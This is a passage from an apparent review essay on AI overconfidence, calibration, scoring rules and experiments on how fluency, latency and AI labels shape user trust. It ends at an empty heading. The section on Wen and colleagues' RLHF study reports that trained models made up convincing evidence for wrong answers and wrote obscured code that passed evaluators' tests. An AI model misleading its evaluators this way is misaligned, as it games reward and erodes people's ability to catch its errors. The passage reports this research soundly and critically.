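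Several studies have asked leading models harder or stranger questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had them read values from images of charts. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed them three handwritten exam answers and asked which writer was 17, which was 28 and which was 45. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could name the person who wrote a text. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to predict which open mathematical conjectures it could settle.

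| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Matching writers to ages | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
| | DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% |
| Naming the author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

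Models that state 90% confidence differ in how often they are right. Claude Fable 5 understated its accuracy on charts and ages. Its successor, Fable 5.2, understated its accuracy when naming authors, and only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and just over 3% for two Gemini 4 models. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost matched its accuracy on two tasks, while the related Sol Ultra's was off by 51 points on the conjectures.

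Lee's figures need the most caution because they rest on only three texts. She chose texts in which formality is a misleading cue to the writer's age: the 17-year-old writes the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual one. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. This may be much less common on texts where the more formal writers are older.

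The conjectures come from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model listed 100 that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. After removing problems that someone had already solved or that had a faulty statement, Khaitan and colleagues had 87 left. The stated probabilities implied about 54 successes. The model settled 9, each with a proof or counterexample in the proof checker Lean.

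The model ranked the problems better than it estimated its chances of solving them. It solved 5% of the problems it had rated at 50–59%, and 3 of the 8 it had rated at 80–89%. The AUC was 0.71, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes. A mathematician could reasonably have started with the highest-rated problems, but not have expected to solve most of them.

Part of this overconfidence comes from how the list was put together. If a model's estimates contain random error, the highest ones will tend to be too high. A mathematician who asks a model to suggest promising problems will see the same effect. The estimates might be less inflated for problems the mathematician chooses.

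GPT-6 models can also be overconfident. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna legal questions with a list of possible court holdings. When the right holding was not on the list, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in these wrong picks averaged 91%. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Luna and the larger GPT-6 Sol check texts for several kinds of error. Both were more overconfident than rival decision models, which return a probability for each of a few fixed verdicts instead of writing text.

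### Why guessing pays

Models have only partial knowledge of much of what people ask about. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", so it matters whether its training and testing reward that answer.

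Benchmarks usually do not reward models for admitting uncertainty, since a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing gives a higher expected score even at $p=0.01$. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit but might still score it below an answer containing a hallucination.

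They propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$E=p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ shows that $E$ is positive when $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above the threshold $t$.

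With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25=3$ points. At a confidence of 0.6, the expected score for answering is $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$, so the model should abstain. At 0.9 it is $0.9-0.1\times3=0.6$, and the model should answer. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would make guessing pay from 67%. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* gives the correct figure of 3.)

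One prominent scoreboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, already deducts points for wrong answers. It tests factual recall and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. When the company launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, on a revised set of questions that is harder for most models.

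Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so a net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines most of the remaining 9%. When it does not give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines. Two Gemini 4 models give a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases. Since their net scores are below 67, they must get fewer than 69% of the questions right and decline nearly all the others. A heavy enough penalty for wrong answers would put the Gemini 4 models ahead of Fable 5.2 on these same answers, so which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

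A model that can answer few questions correctly can also easily achieve a low rate of wrong answers by declining often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, just behind the two Gemini models. The rate is therefore informative only together with the share of right answers.

### What human raters reward

Chatbots may sound sure of their answers because of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

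The raters' preference for fluent, confident answers can pass through all of these steps. As a result, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, a plausible invention is rewarded more than an admission of ignorance. Some direct evidence comes from Leng and colleagues (cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues), who found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

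In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to catch. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model on ratings of similar arguments and another on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs, so for the programming task they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest automatic tests. This reward stood in for human raters, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own in a pilot study.

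New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they approved, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and the share of all their judgments that were mistaken.

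| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgments mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss between the two answers. They still took care, using the full three minutes both times on the reading task and writing slightly more tests for the later programs.

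The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Before training, a model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed the error. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

The experiment supports part of the training account, that rewarding what looks right can make errors more persuasive. It did not isolate the effect of a confident tone, because the arguments changed in several ways at once. The models were also small and are now old, and the evaluators had little time. For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the output was correct. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem comes from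 what the training rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating the right percentage. Let $c$ be the stated confidence, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Deducting $(c-y)^2$ from the model's reward costs it on average

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$$

The expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right, so the score rewards honest confidence. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

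Under this rule alone, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and receive no penalty. Adding one point for a right answer prevents this. If the model's stated confidence equals the probability $p$ that its answer is right, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The combined reward therefore favors both answering as well as possible and reporting confidence accurately.

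*Position* (2026) proposes a variant in which the model estimates its chance of success before it answers, and cites Damani and colleagues for similar earlier training. The approach can work, at least in part. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues trained a language model in 2022 to state percentages that tracked its accuracy well. Other methods correct the reward model's bias toward confident answers.

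Better calibration does not guarantee better decisions about when to abstain. *Commit or Abstain?* describes training a small legal model on both the correct answers and the probabilities from a decision model called Jev. This cut its calibration error on ordinary questions from 0.043 to 0.022. When the list of options might not contain the right one, the model abstained more often than before but was no more accurate overall.

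The reward also requires questions with known answers. Developers have many in mathematics and trivia, but far fewer for advice about a lease or a career. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* notes that even informative self-assessments become less reliable when the questions differ from earlier ones. A model could therefore learn to state accurate percentages on trivia and still be overconfident about a lease.

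Even a perfectly calibrated percentage helps only if the user sees it. *Commit or Abstain?* points out that language models do not state their confidence in normal use. GPT-6 Luna gave its 91% confidence because the researchers asked for a number, and someone with an ordinary legal question would have received only the wrong holding.

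## Whether polished, fast answers raise trust by themselves

Users who get an answer without a confidence percentage have to judge it by other means, such as how well it reads, how quickly it arrived, or what they already think of AI. A typical chatbot answer is fluent and fast, and the user knows that a machine wrote it, so experimenters have to vary these factors one at a time to find out which of them raises trust.

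### Ease and confidence as signs of truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that stood out from the white background and others in colours that were harder to read. People judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often. Colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, so the readers must have treated ease of reading as a sign of truth.

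Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, also found that people judge statements that are easy to process to be more true, but the effect reversed after a learning phase in which the easy statements tended to be false. Readers apparently learn from experience whether ease is a sign of truth. Someone who grew up on edited books and newspapers had good reason to think it was. Regular chatbot users could in principle unlearn the connection, but only if they found out which smooth answers were wrong.

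Another finding limits how much fluency can explain about trust in chatbots. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008), in *Discrepant Fluency Increases Subjective Truth*, found that an easy-to-process statement seemed truer when what came before it was harder. A chatbot's answers are all about equally smooth, so the contrast would have to come from elsewhere, such as badly written forum posts the user read before asking the chatbot.

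People also take a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy, a habit known as the confidence heuristic. This often works because people tend to be more confident when they are more likely to be right. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) cites earlier work in which groups decided better than individuals only if the members shared how confident they were. Speakers can state their confidence ("I am sure"), but people also infer it from tone of voice, movement and speed.

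Suppose a colleague answers 100 questions and gets 80 right (all numbers are invented). She sounds certain about 60 answers, and 57 of those are right. She hedges on the other 40, and 23 of those are right. A listener who checks only the 40 hedged answers will catch 17 of her 20 mistakes. If a chatbot also gets 80 right but sounds certain every time, the listener can't tell from its tone which answers to check, and checking 40 at random will catch eight mistakes on average.

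*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. After the error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible. People who expect to meet their audience again therefore have a reason not to bluff. But this correction, like Unkelbach's learning phase, depends on someone discovering the error.

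Machine-written text weakens both rules of thumb. A person who writes a clear page about KRAS inhibitors has normally spent time reading about them, and a person who hasn't will probably misuse a term somewhere. A language model can write the page just as easily when its central claim is false. *Honest Non-Signals* (2026), an essay named after a concept of Andrew Maynard's, describes the same problem with chatbot apologies. A person's confession is usually good evidence of what they did, but a chatbot's is poor evidence of what happened earlier in the conversation, because an admission is the likely continuation when a user accuses it of having done something wrong.

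*On trusting chatbots*, by the philosopher P.D. Magnus, surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge to those strategies. A reader unsure about a stranger's article can ask who wrote it and what that person knows, but a chatbot's answer has no author whose record on the subject the reader could look up.

### Studies of style in AI answers

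Polish may not raise trust in AI answers by much. To measure its effect, an experimenter would need to present the same claims, with the same errors, in both smooth and clumsy prose. The readers should also differ in how much they know, because someone who already knows the answer has little need to judge it by its style.

*Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind with experts. It varies the fluency of an AI decision-support system while keeping the analysis the same, including a planted logical error, to test whether experts who get the more eloquent version miss the error more often. The conference abstract gives the design and expected contributions but no results, so for now it is evidence only that researchers take the possibility seriously.

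In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymised language models over three rounds. The evaluators often mixed up criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. The reader account predicts this, but the researchers did not vary fluency, and they changed the tasks and rating forms between rounds. The evaluators may have been tired, or the later tasks may have been too hard for them to judge in any other way.

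In an experiment reported in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Dandan Wang, 2026), US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims and then rated the credibility of its responses. Differences between readers mattered most. Readers found the responses more credible if they accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger. Among features of the text, a positive tone and richer meaning were associated with higher credibility.

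These are correlations, and Wang's design probably understates the effect of polish on trust. Everyone in the study read ChatGPT, which rarely writes badly, so polish hardly varied and couldn't explain much of the variation in ratings. The result does suggest that, among people who all read fluent text, prior attitudes explain more of the differences in trust than style does.

A chatbot's style can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people searching for information with a chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often when it had a warm style, even though they had fact-checking tools. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations also raise users' confidence, and McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a Penn State study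 in which a conversational tone increased trust in misinformation. But text can be fluent without being warm, long-winded or chatty, as in most encyclopaedia articles, so these results don't show how plain, well-written prose affects trust.

### Identical behaviour under two labels

Colombatto and Fleming ran seven experiments in which the agents being judged produced no prose. All seven were preregistered, meaning that the plans were filed in advance. In most of them, participants watched an agent decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident they thought the agent was, using a slider from 0 to 100. Each participant saw two agents, one introduced as another person and one as a robot or a computer algorithm. The same rules generated both agents' accuracy and response times.

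The table gives the average confidence that participants attributed to each agent. Experiments 5 and 7 had different designs.

| Experiment | What the agents did | Artificial agent | Other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found the pattern, with human response times | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | Found the pattern, with fast, regular response times | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | As in 2, with the robot now called a "computer algorithm" and no pictures of the agents | 56.8 | 48.0 |
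| 4 | Chose which of two countries had more (or fewer) people | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| 6 | Named the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

In the first experiment, participants estimated the robot's confidence as 8.5 points higher than the person's. They estimated confidence as 10.7 points higher for right choices than for wrong ones, so whether the agent was labelled a robot or a person made almost as much difference as whether it was right. The gap between robot and person was largest at the start and then shrank, but it did not disappear, even though participants received regular feedback on how far their estimates were from the agent's confidence. In this experiment and the next four, participants also rated the artificial agent as more competent and more trustworthy.

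The gap was only four points for the question about countries. For emotions there was no significant difference overall, and the agent that seemed more confident varied with the order in which participants watched them. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people infer an agent's confidence from how capable they expect it to be, and that they expect machines to be better than humans at finding patterns but not at reading faces.

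The seventh experiment tested that idea with two algorithms. Participants first watched one that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time, and were told after each choice whether it was correct. In the second phase, both algorithms were right 65% of the time and participants received no feedback. They still attributed more confidence to the algorithm that had done better in the first phase (58.9 versus 55.1). Because the researchers had created the difference in expectations, this is good evidence that beliefs about an agent's ability affect how confident it seems.

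It is weaker evidence that such beliefs explain the whole gap between humans and machines. A 25-point difference in observed accuracy changed attributed confidence by less than four points, while the label changed it by 9 to 12 points in the first three experiments. People's long-held beliefs about computers may outweigh what they can learn from a few dozen trials. People may also think that machines have no doubts, however often the machines are wrong.

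In the seventh experiment the participants' inference was fairly sensible, although Colombatto and Fleming call the effect an "illusion of confidence". If the two phases are weighted equally, the first algorithm was right 72% of the time and the second just under 60%. Nobody told the participants that the algorithms had changed, so a careful observer would have kept expecting the first to do better.

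The fifth experiment is the closest to ordinary use, because participants made their own choice, saw an adviser's choice and could switch. They disagreed with the adviser on 36% of trials and switched on 30% of those. Colombatto and Fleming report that participants switched more often for the algorithm than for the person. But their printed averages, 1.87 for the algorithm and 0.45 for the person, don't fit the 30% overall rate. If the averages are log odds of switching, the usual scale for their statistical model, the switching rates would be 87% and 61%. If they are log odds of keeping the first choice, they would roughly fit the 30%, but participants would then have followed the person more. Until someone checks this against the data, the attributed-confidence and trust ratings are better evidence than the switching.

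Simply believing that a partner is a machine can also affect how people see their own answers. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment that varied only whether participants believed their partner was a machine or a human. Those who believed it was a machine were less confident, even when they were right. Participants changed their answers more often when they felt unsure. A user who thinks an AI is surer than a person would be, and so feels less sure of their own answer, has two reasons to accept the AI's answer instead.

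These results count against one prediction of the dissent, that people trust an answer less when it comes from an AI. On tasks with a clear right answer, participants trusted the artificial agent more. But the finding is narrow, because the agents only picked from a few options and most of the experiments date from the winter and spring after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. People who have used chatbots for years and caught some of their mistakes may have different expectations. The confidence people attribute to an agent also differs from their own confidence in its answer, since they can think it is very sure of itself and wrong.

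### Fast answers and slow ones

Participants in Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment attributed more confidence to choices that came faster, and speed mattered somewhat more for the robot than for the person. The second experiment fits this. It used response times of about a quarter of a second, and the average rating was 6 points higher for the person and 10 points higher for the robot than in the first. (The comparison is rough, because the participants were different people and the agents' accuracy came from another source.)

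*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. In the study, 240 people used a GPT-4o chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing the first word of each response, then displayed the rest at the same rate for everyone. About half the participants worked on creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others on advice tasks, such as helping a friend who was considering a career change. Participants then rated the responses on scales from 1 to 7.

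| Wait before the first word | Thoughtfulness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 6.19 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 6.44 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | Not significantly different from either |

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% wrote that the AI seemed to be thinking or processing. About 45% said the delay made little or no difference, and 14% wondered if there was a technical fault, most often after the longest waits.

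ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You* (2026) attributes the result to the effort heuristic, the habit of judging quality by apparent effort. It also reports the researchers' warning that novices might trust a system too much if its makers slowed it down for effect.

That warning goes beyond what the ratings support. The delay had no significant effect on agreement with the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant". Waiting could still affect trust, since average trust in the six groups ranged from 5.80 to 6.19, a spread about as wide as the effect on thoughtfulness. The delay also didn't measurably change how often people prompted the chatbot or copied its text.

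Participants in the experiment also wrote their own prompts, so each got different text from the same model. Random assignment should even this out on average, but Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose real waits ran more than 20% over the intended ones. The limit was 0.4 extra seconds in the two-second group and four in the twenty-second group. The people left in the two-second group may therefore have had faster connections or shorter conversations than the others.

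The two sets of results are compatible because some of the studies measured how confident an agent seemed and others measured how thoughtful a response seemed. A contestant who presses the buzzer at once seems sure of the answer, while a friend who replies at once to a long message about leaving a career seems not to have thought about it. If the friend waited, they might seem more careful but less certain, so a single pause could raise one rating and lower the other.

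The tasks differed as well. Choosing one of two pictures takes a person a second or two, and hesitation suggests that the choice was difficult, but people don't expect instant advice on a job offer. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may find a delay reassuring when they expect a task to be complex, but may take it for incompetence or failure when they expect speed, as with a factual question. The delays also barely overlapped, since response times in the first pattern experiment ran up to about three seconds and most of the chatbot's delays were longer.

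Whether waiting is a misleading cue depends on what causes it. In this experiment, the wait was unrelated to answer quality because the software had held the text back. Real chatbots often let users choose between a quick mode and a slower one that reasons for longer and is meant to be more accurate, so it is reasonable to expect better answers from the slower mode. An overloaded server can cause the same pause without improving the answer, and the user normally cannot tell which caused the delay.

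### Polish, speed and belief compared

Of the three influences, belief about AI has the strongest evidence, though mostly for how confident a machine seems and how trustworthy people say it is. It raised the confidence people attributed to the machine by about 4 to 12 points out of 100 on tasks with right answers, but made no overall difference on tasks about emotions. Speed also affects impressions, but the direction depends on the task and the question, and a pause can make advice look better. None of these studies showed that people trusted a chatbot more because it was fast.

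The effect of polish on trust is the hardest to judge. The colour experiments make it plausible that smooth text gains some credibility just by being easy to read, but they varied the legibility of the type, which is very different from how well a paragraph is written. The experiment by Wen and colleagues on training with human feedback can't isolate the effect of polish, because the training changed the models' arguments as well as their prose.

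Polish may affect users more by removing signs of error than by adding trust. In that experiment, contradictions had exposed some of the errors before the training. A misused term or a garbled sentence can also expose errors in a person's answer. Users who already expect a chatbot to be right can accept a smooth answer without being persuaded, as long as nothing in it makes them stop and check.

This is a hypothesis, but it can be tested. If it is right, adding a few clumsy sentences to a wrong answer should lower trust more than further polishing a smooth answer raises it. The drop should also be larger for readers who know little about the subject, because they have fewer other ways to judge the answer. An experimenter could vary the delay and whether the same answers are attributed to an AI or a person, to compare the effects of fluency, speed and source directly. The experimenter would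 measure how often people accept wrong answers and how often they accept right ones, because clumsy prose would not help if it made people reject everything.

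## How well users tell right answers from wrong ones

People who on average trust a chatbot too much can still catch most of its errors if its wrong answers seem less convincing to them than its right ones, because they then know which answers to check. In experiments so far, wrong answers have seemed almost as convincing as right ones, and people who took wrong advice from an AI were often more confident than people who had no help.

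### Judging an answer from its explanation

Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them how likely the answer was to be right. Each of the 301 US-based participants judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions.

In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' default explanations. The table compares these participants' confidence in the answers with the models' internal confidence.

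| Model | Right answers | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of user confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, a typical participant would have rated the right one more likely to be correct about six times in ten, while the models' internal confidence would have been higher for the right one about three times in four. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

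The participants may have done slightly better than the table shows, because people often give the same round percentage twice and the researchers' printed formula has no term for ties. If their program used that formula, it counted every tie as a failure.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were right more often than they were. Their expected calibration error was about 0.29 in the experiments with GPT-3.5. Part of this overconfidence comes from the choice of questions, which the researchers spread roughly evenly over the levels of internal confidence. Low-confidence answers were therefore more common than in the full exam, so someone with a realistic idea of GPT-3.5's usual score would have been overconfident on this selection. The selection does not explain the low AUC well, though, because a mix of easy and hard questions should make right and wrong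 answers easier to tell apart.

Participants who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600 for GPT-3.5's answers, against 0.579 for the rest. That difference is too small to count as evidence that knowing the subject helps. But participants rated their own knowledge, and the study did not recruit experts.

All three models are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the experiment doesn't show whether their remaining mistakes are easier or harder to spot.

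### Longer explanations and franker wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 people explanations in nine versions, combining three lengths with three degrees of certainty. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Explanations of the third length had about nine words and no reasoning, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

Participants were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was a hundred words longer. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the nine words.

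The stated certainty strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "somewhat sure" and highest after "sure". People evidently understood these phrases, so the obvious next step was to make them accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues used ratings they already had to estimate the effect of matching wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. Among those ratings, user confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and separated right from wrong answers better than it had with the default explanations. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect because the wording varied independently of the answer. But people who always received matched wording might learn to rely on it more, or might stop noticing it.

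Better judgments about the model's answers did not lead to better answers from the participants. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an answer themselves, using the model's response and their own knowledge. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

The participants knew enough to do better than chance when they switched answers, but not enough to do better than the model's answers they had rejected. If the model was wrong in 61% of those cases, picking one of the other three options at random would have been right only about 20% of the time. Recognising a doubtful answer is mainly useful to someone who can then look up the right one.

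### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An AI answer can also change whether people think they know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Only some participants had an AI to consult, but all of them could decline to answer any question.

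The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong almost every time. In the first of the five experiments, participants put their questions to the live model. In the next three, participants who asked for advice saw one of three answers the model had produced earlier. In the last, participants saw the advice without asking for it. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

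| Experiment | Payment | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | Answered correctly, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | No | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. People with AI answered more questions overall, so the advice led them to answer some they would have skipped. But on roughly 18 questions in every 100, it must have replaced an answer that would have been correct.

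The second experiment also asked participants how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, their average confidence was 29.6, and they got 28% of the questions right, so on average they judged themselves almost perfectly. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 and accuracy fell to 10%. (Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, which would explain why fewer people declined to answer in this experiment than in the others.)

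Payment helped a little. When paid, people who could choose whether to ask for advice asked less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and gave more right answers. But in that experiment, paid participants with AI still lost about six cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would do less to bring back "I don't know" when AI was available, but none of the three experiments supported this.

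Because the advice was wrong, the extra answers can't be explained by the AI having told people what they needed to know. Taking the advice may still have seemed sensible at the time, since participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Three better models, including GPT-5.5, frequently got five of the six questions right, so someone used to such models would have had good reason to expect help. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same degree when the advice is usually right. It presumably would, and the change would then be welcome.

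The results are therefore little evidence of how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. But they do show that people given a wrong answer by an AI had hardly any sense that it was wrong, even on questions where many of them would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

### Cognitive surrender

Film details are hard to work out by reasoning, so perhaps people could only accept or reject the advice as it stood. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that participants could solve for themselves, taken from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question in the test has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

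Shaw and Nave built GPT-4o into the survey, with hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. Participants could use it or ignore it. The three main experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in total.

In the first experiment, people with access to the AI consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Across all questions, including those on which they did not consult the AI, they answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without access.

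Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% overstates how many people abandoned their own answer, because more than half of the answers from people without AI were also wrong, and the AI gave the intuitive wrong answer. Some participants probably thought of 10 cents, asked the AI, and took its agreement as confirmation. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable. If wrong advice affected only the questions on which people consulted the AI, it lowered their accuracy on those questions by about 27 percentage points.

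These follow rates can be converted into an AUC. For a yes-or-no judgment, with ties counted as half, it is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\tfrac12\,(1+f_{\text{right}}-f_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $f_{\text{right}}$ and $f_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of right and wrong advice that people followed. For the first experiment this gives $(1+0.927-0.798)/2=0.56$, close to the 0.59 or so that Steyvers and colleagues found with different questions and a different method. People noticed some errors in both studies, but not many.

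Access to the AI also raised participants' confidence, from 65% to 77%. This increase was more reasonable than the one in the film experiments, because the advice was right about half the time and average accuracy rose by about five points. But participants who happened to receive more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the others.

A third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would help people do better. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they were right.

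| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, when they consulted the AI | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, when they consulted the AI | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct on a question without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

By the same formula, the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.67. Participants also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become more selective rather than more suspicious. This supports the dissent, which depends on users adjusting when they discover errors. However, participants received payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A motivated person could also solve these puzzles by thinking longer, so feedback might help less when someone asks about a drug.

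Even with payment and feedback, people did worse with a wrong AI than with none. The shortfall actually grew, from about 12 points to 19, because the incentives improved unaided answers even more than they improved answers given alongside wrong advice. (The unaided figures are rough, because each participant answered only one question without AI.)

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often. In the second experiment, time pressure lowered accuracy but did not measurably change how selective people were about the advice.

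### Why past success misleads

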